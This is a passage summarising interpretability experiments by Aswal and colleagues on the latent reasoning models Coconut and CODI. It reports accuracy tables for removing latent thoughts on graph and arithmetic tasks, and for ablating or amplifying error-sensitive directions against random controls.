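Earlier work on one of these models, Coconut, found that it seemed to search several routes through a graph in its latent thoughts and then narrow them down. Aswal and colleagues trained a control in the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the fed-back hidden states with fixed learned tokens. The control showed the same pattern, so the pattern was not evidence that feeding back hidden states caused the search.

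They then removed the latent thoughts, or the control's tokens, and measured accuracy on two tasks. CODI is another latent reasoning model.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
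| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut clearly depends on its latent thoughts for arithmetic, but not for the graph task. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without latent thoughts than with them. It had probably practised writing out its steps more often, so removing the thoughts may have made it switch to a better method. In that case, the result would not show how the model works when its latent thoughts are present.

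To study the thoughts without removing them entirely, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in which small changes most affected the model's error. They either removed the part of each thought along these directions or multiplied it by up to 100. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

In arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use those directions. Amplification was less informative, because amplifying random directions changed the answers about as often as amplifying the sensitive ones.

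In the graph task, removing the sensitive directions did not reduce accuracy. But strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the control more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts have a graded influence, rather than being simply used or unused. The amplification result supports the narrower claim that these directions can change the answer when they are much larger than usual. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that interventions can push a model into states it would not normally reach.
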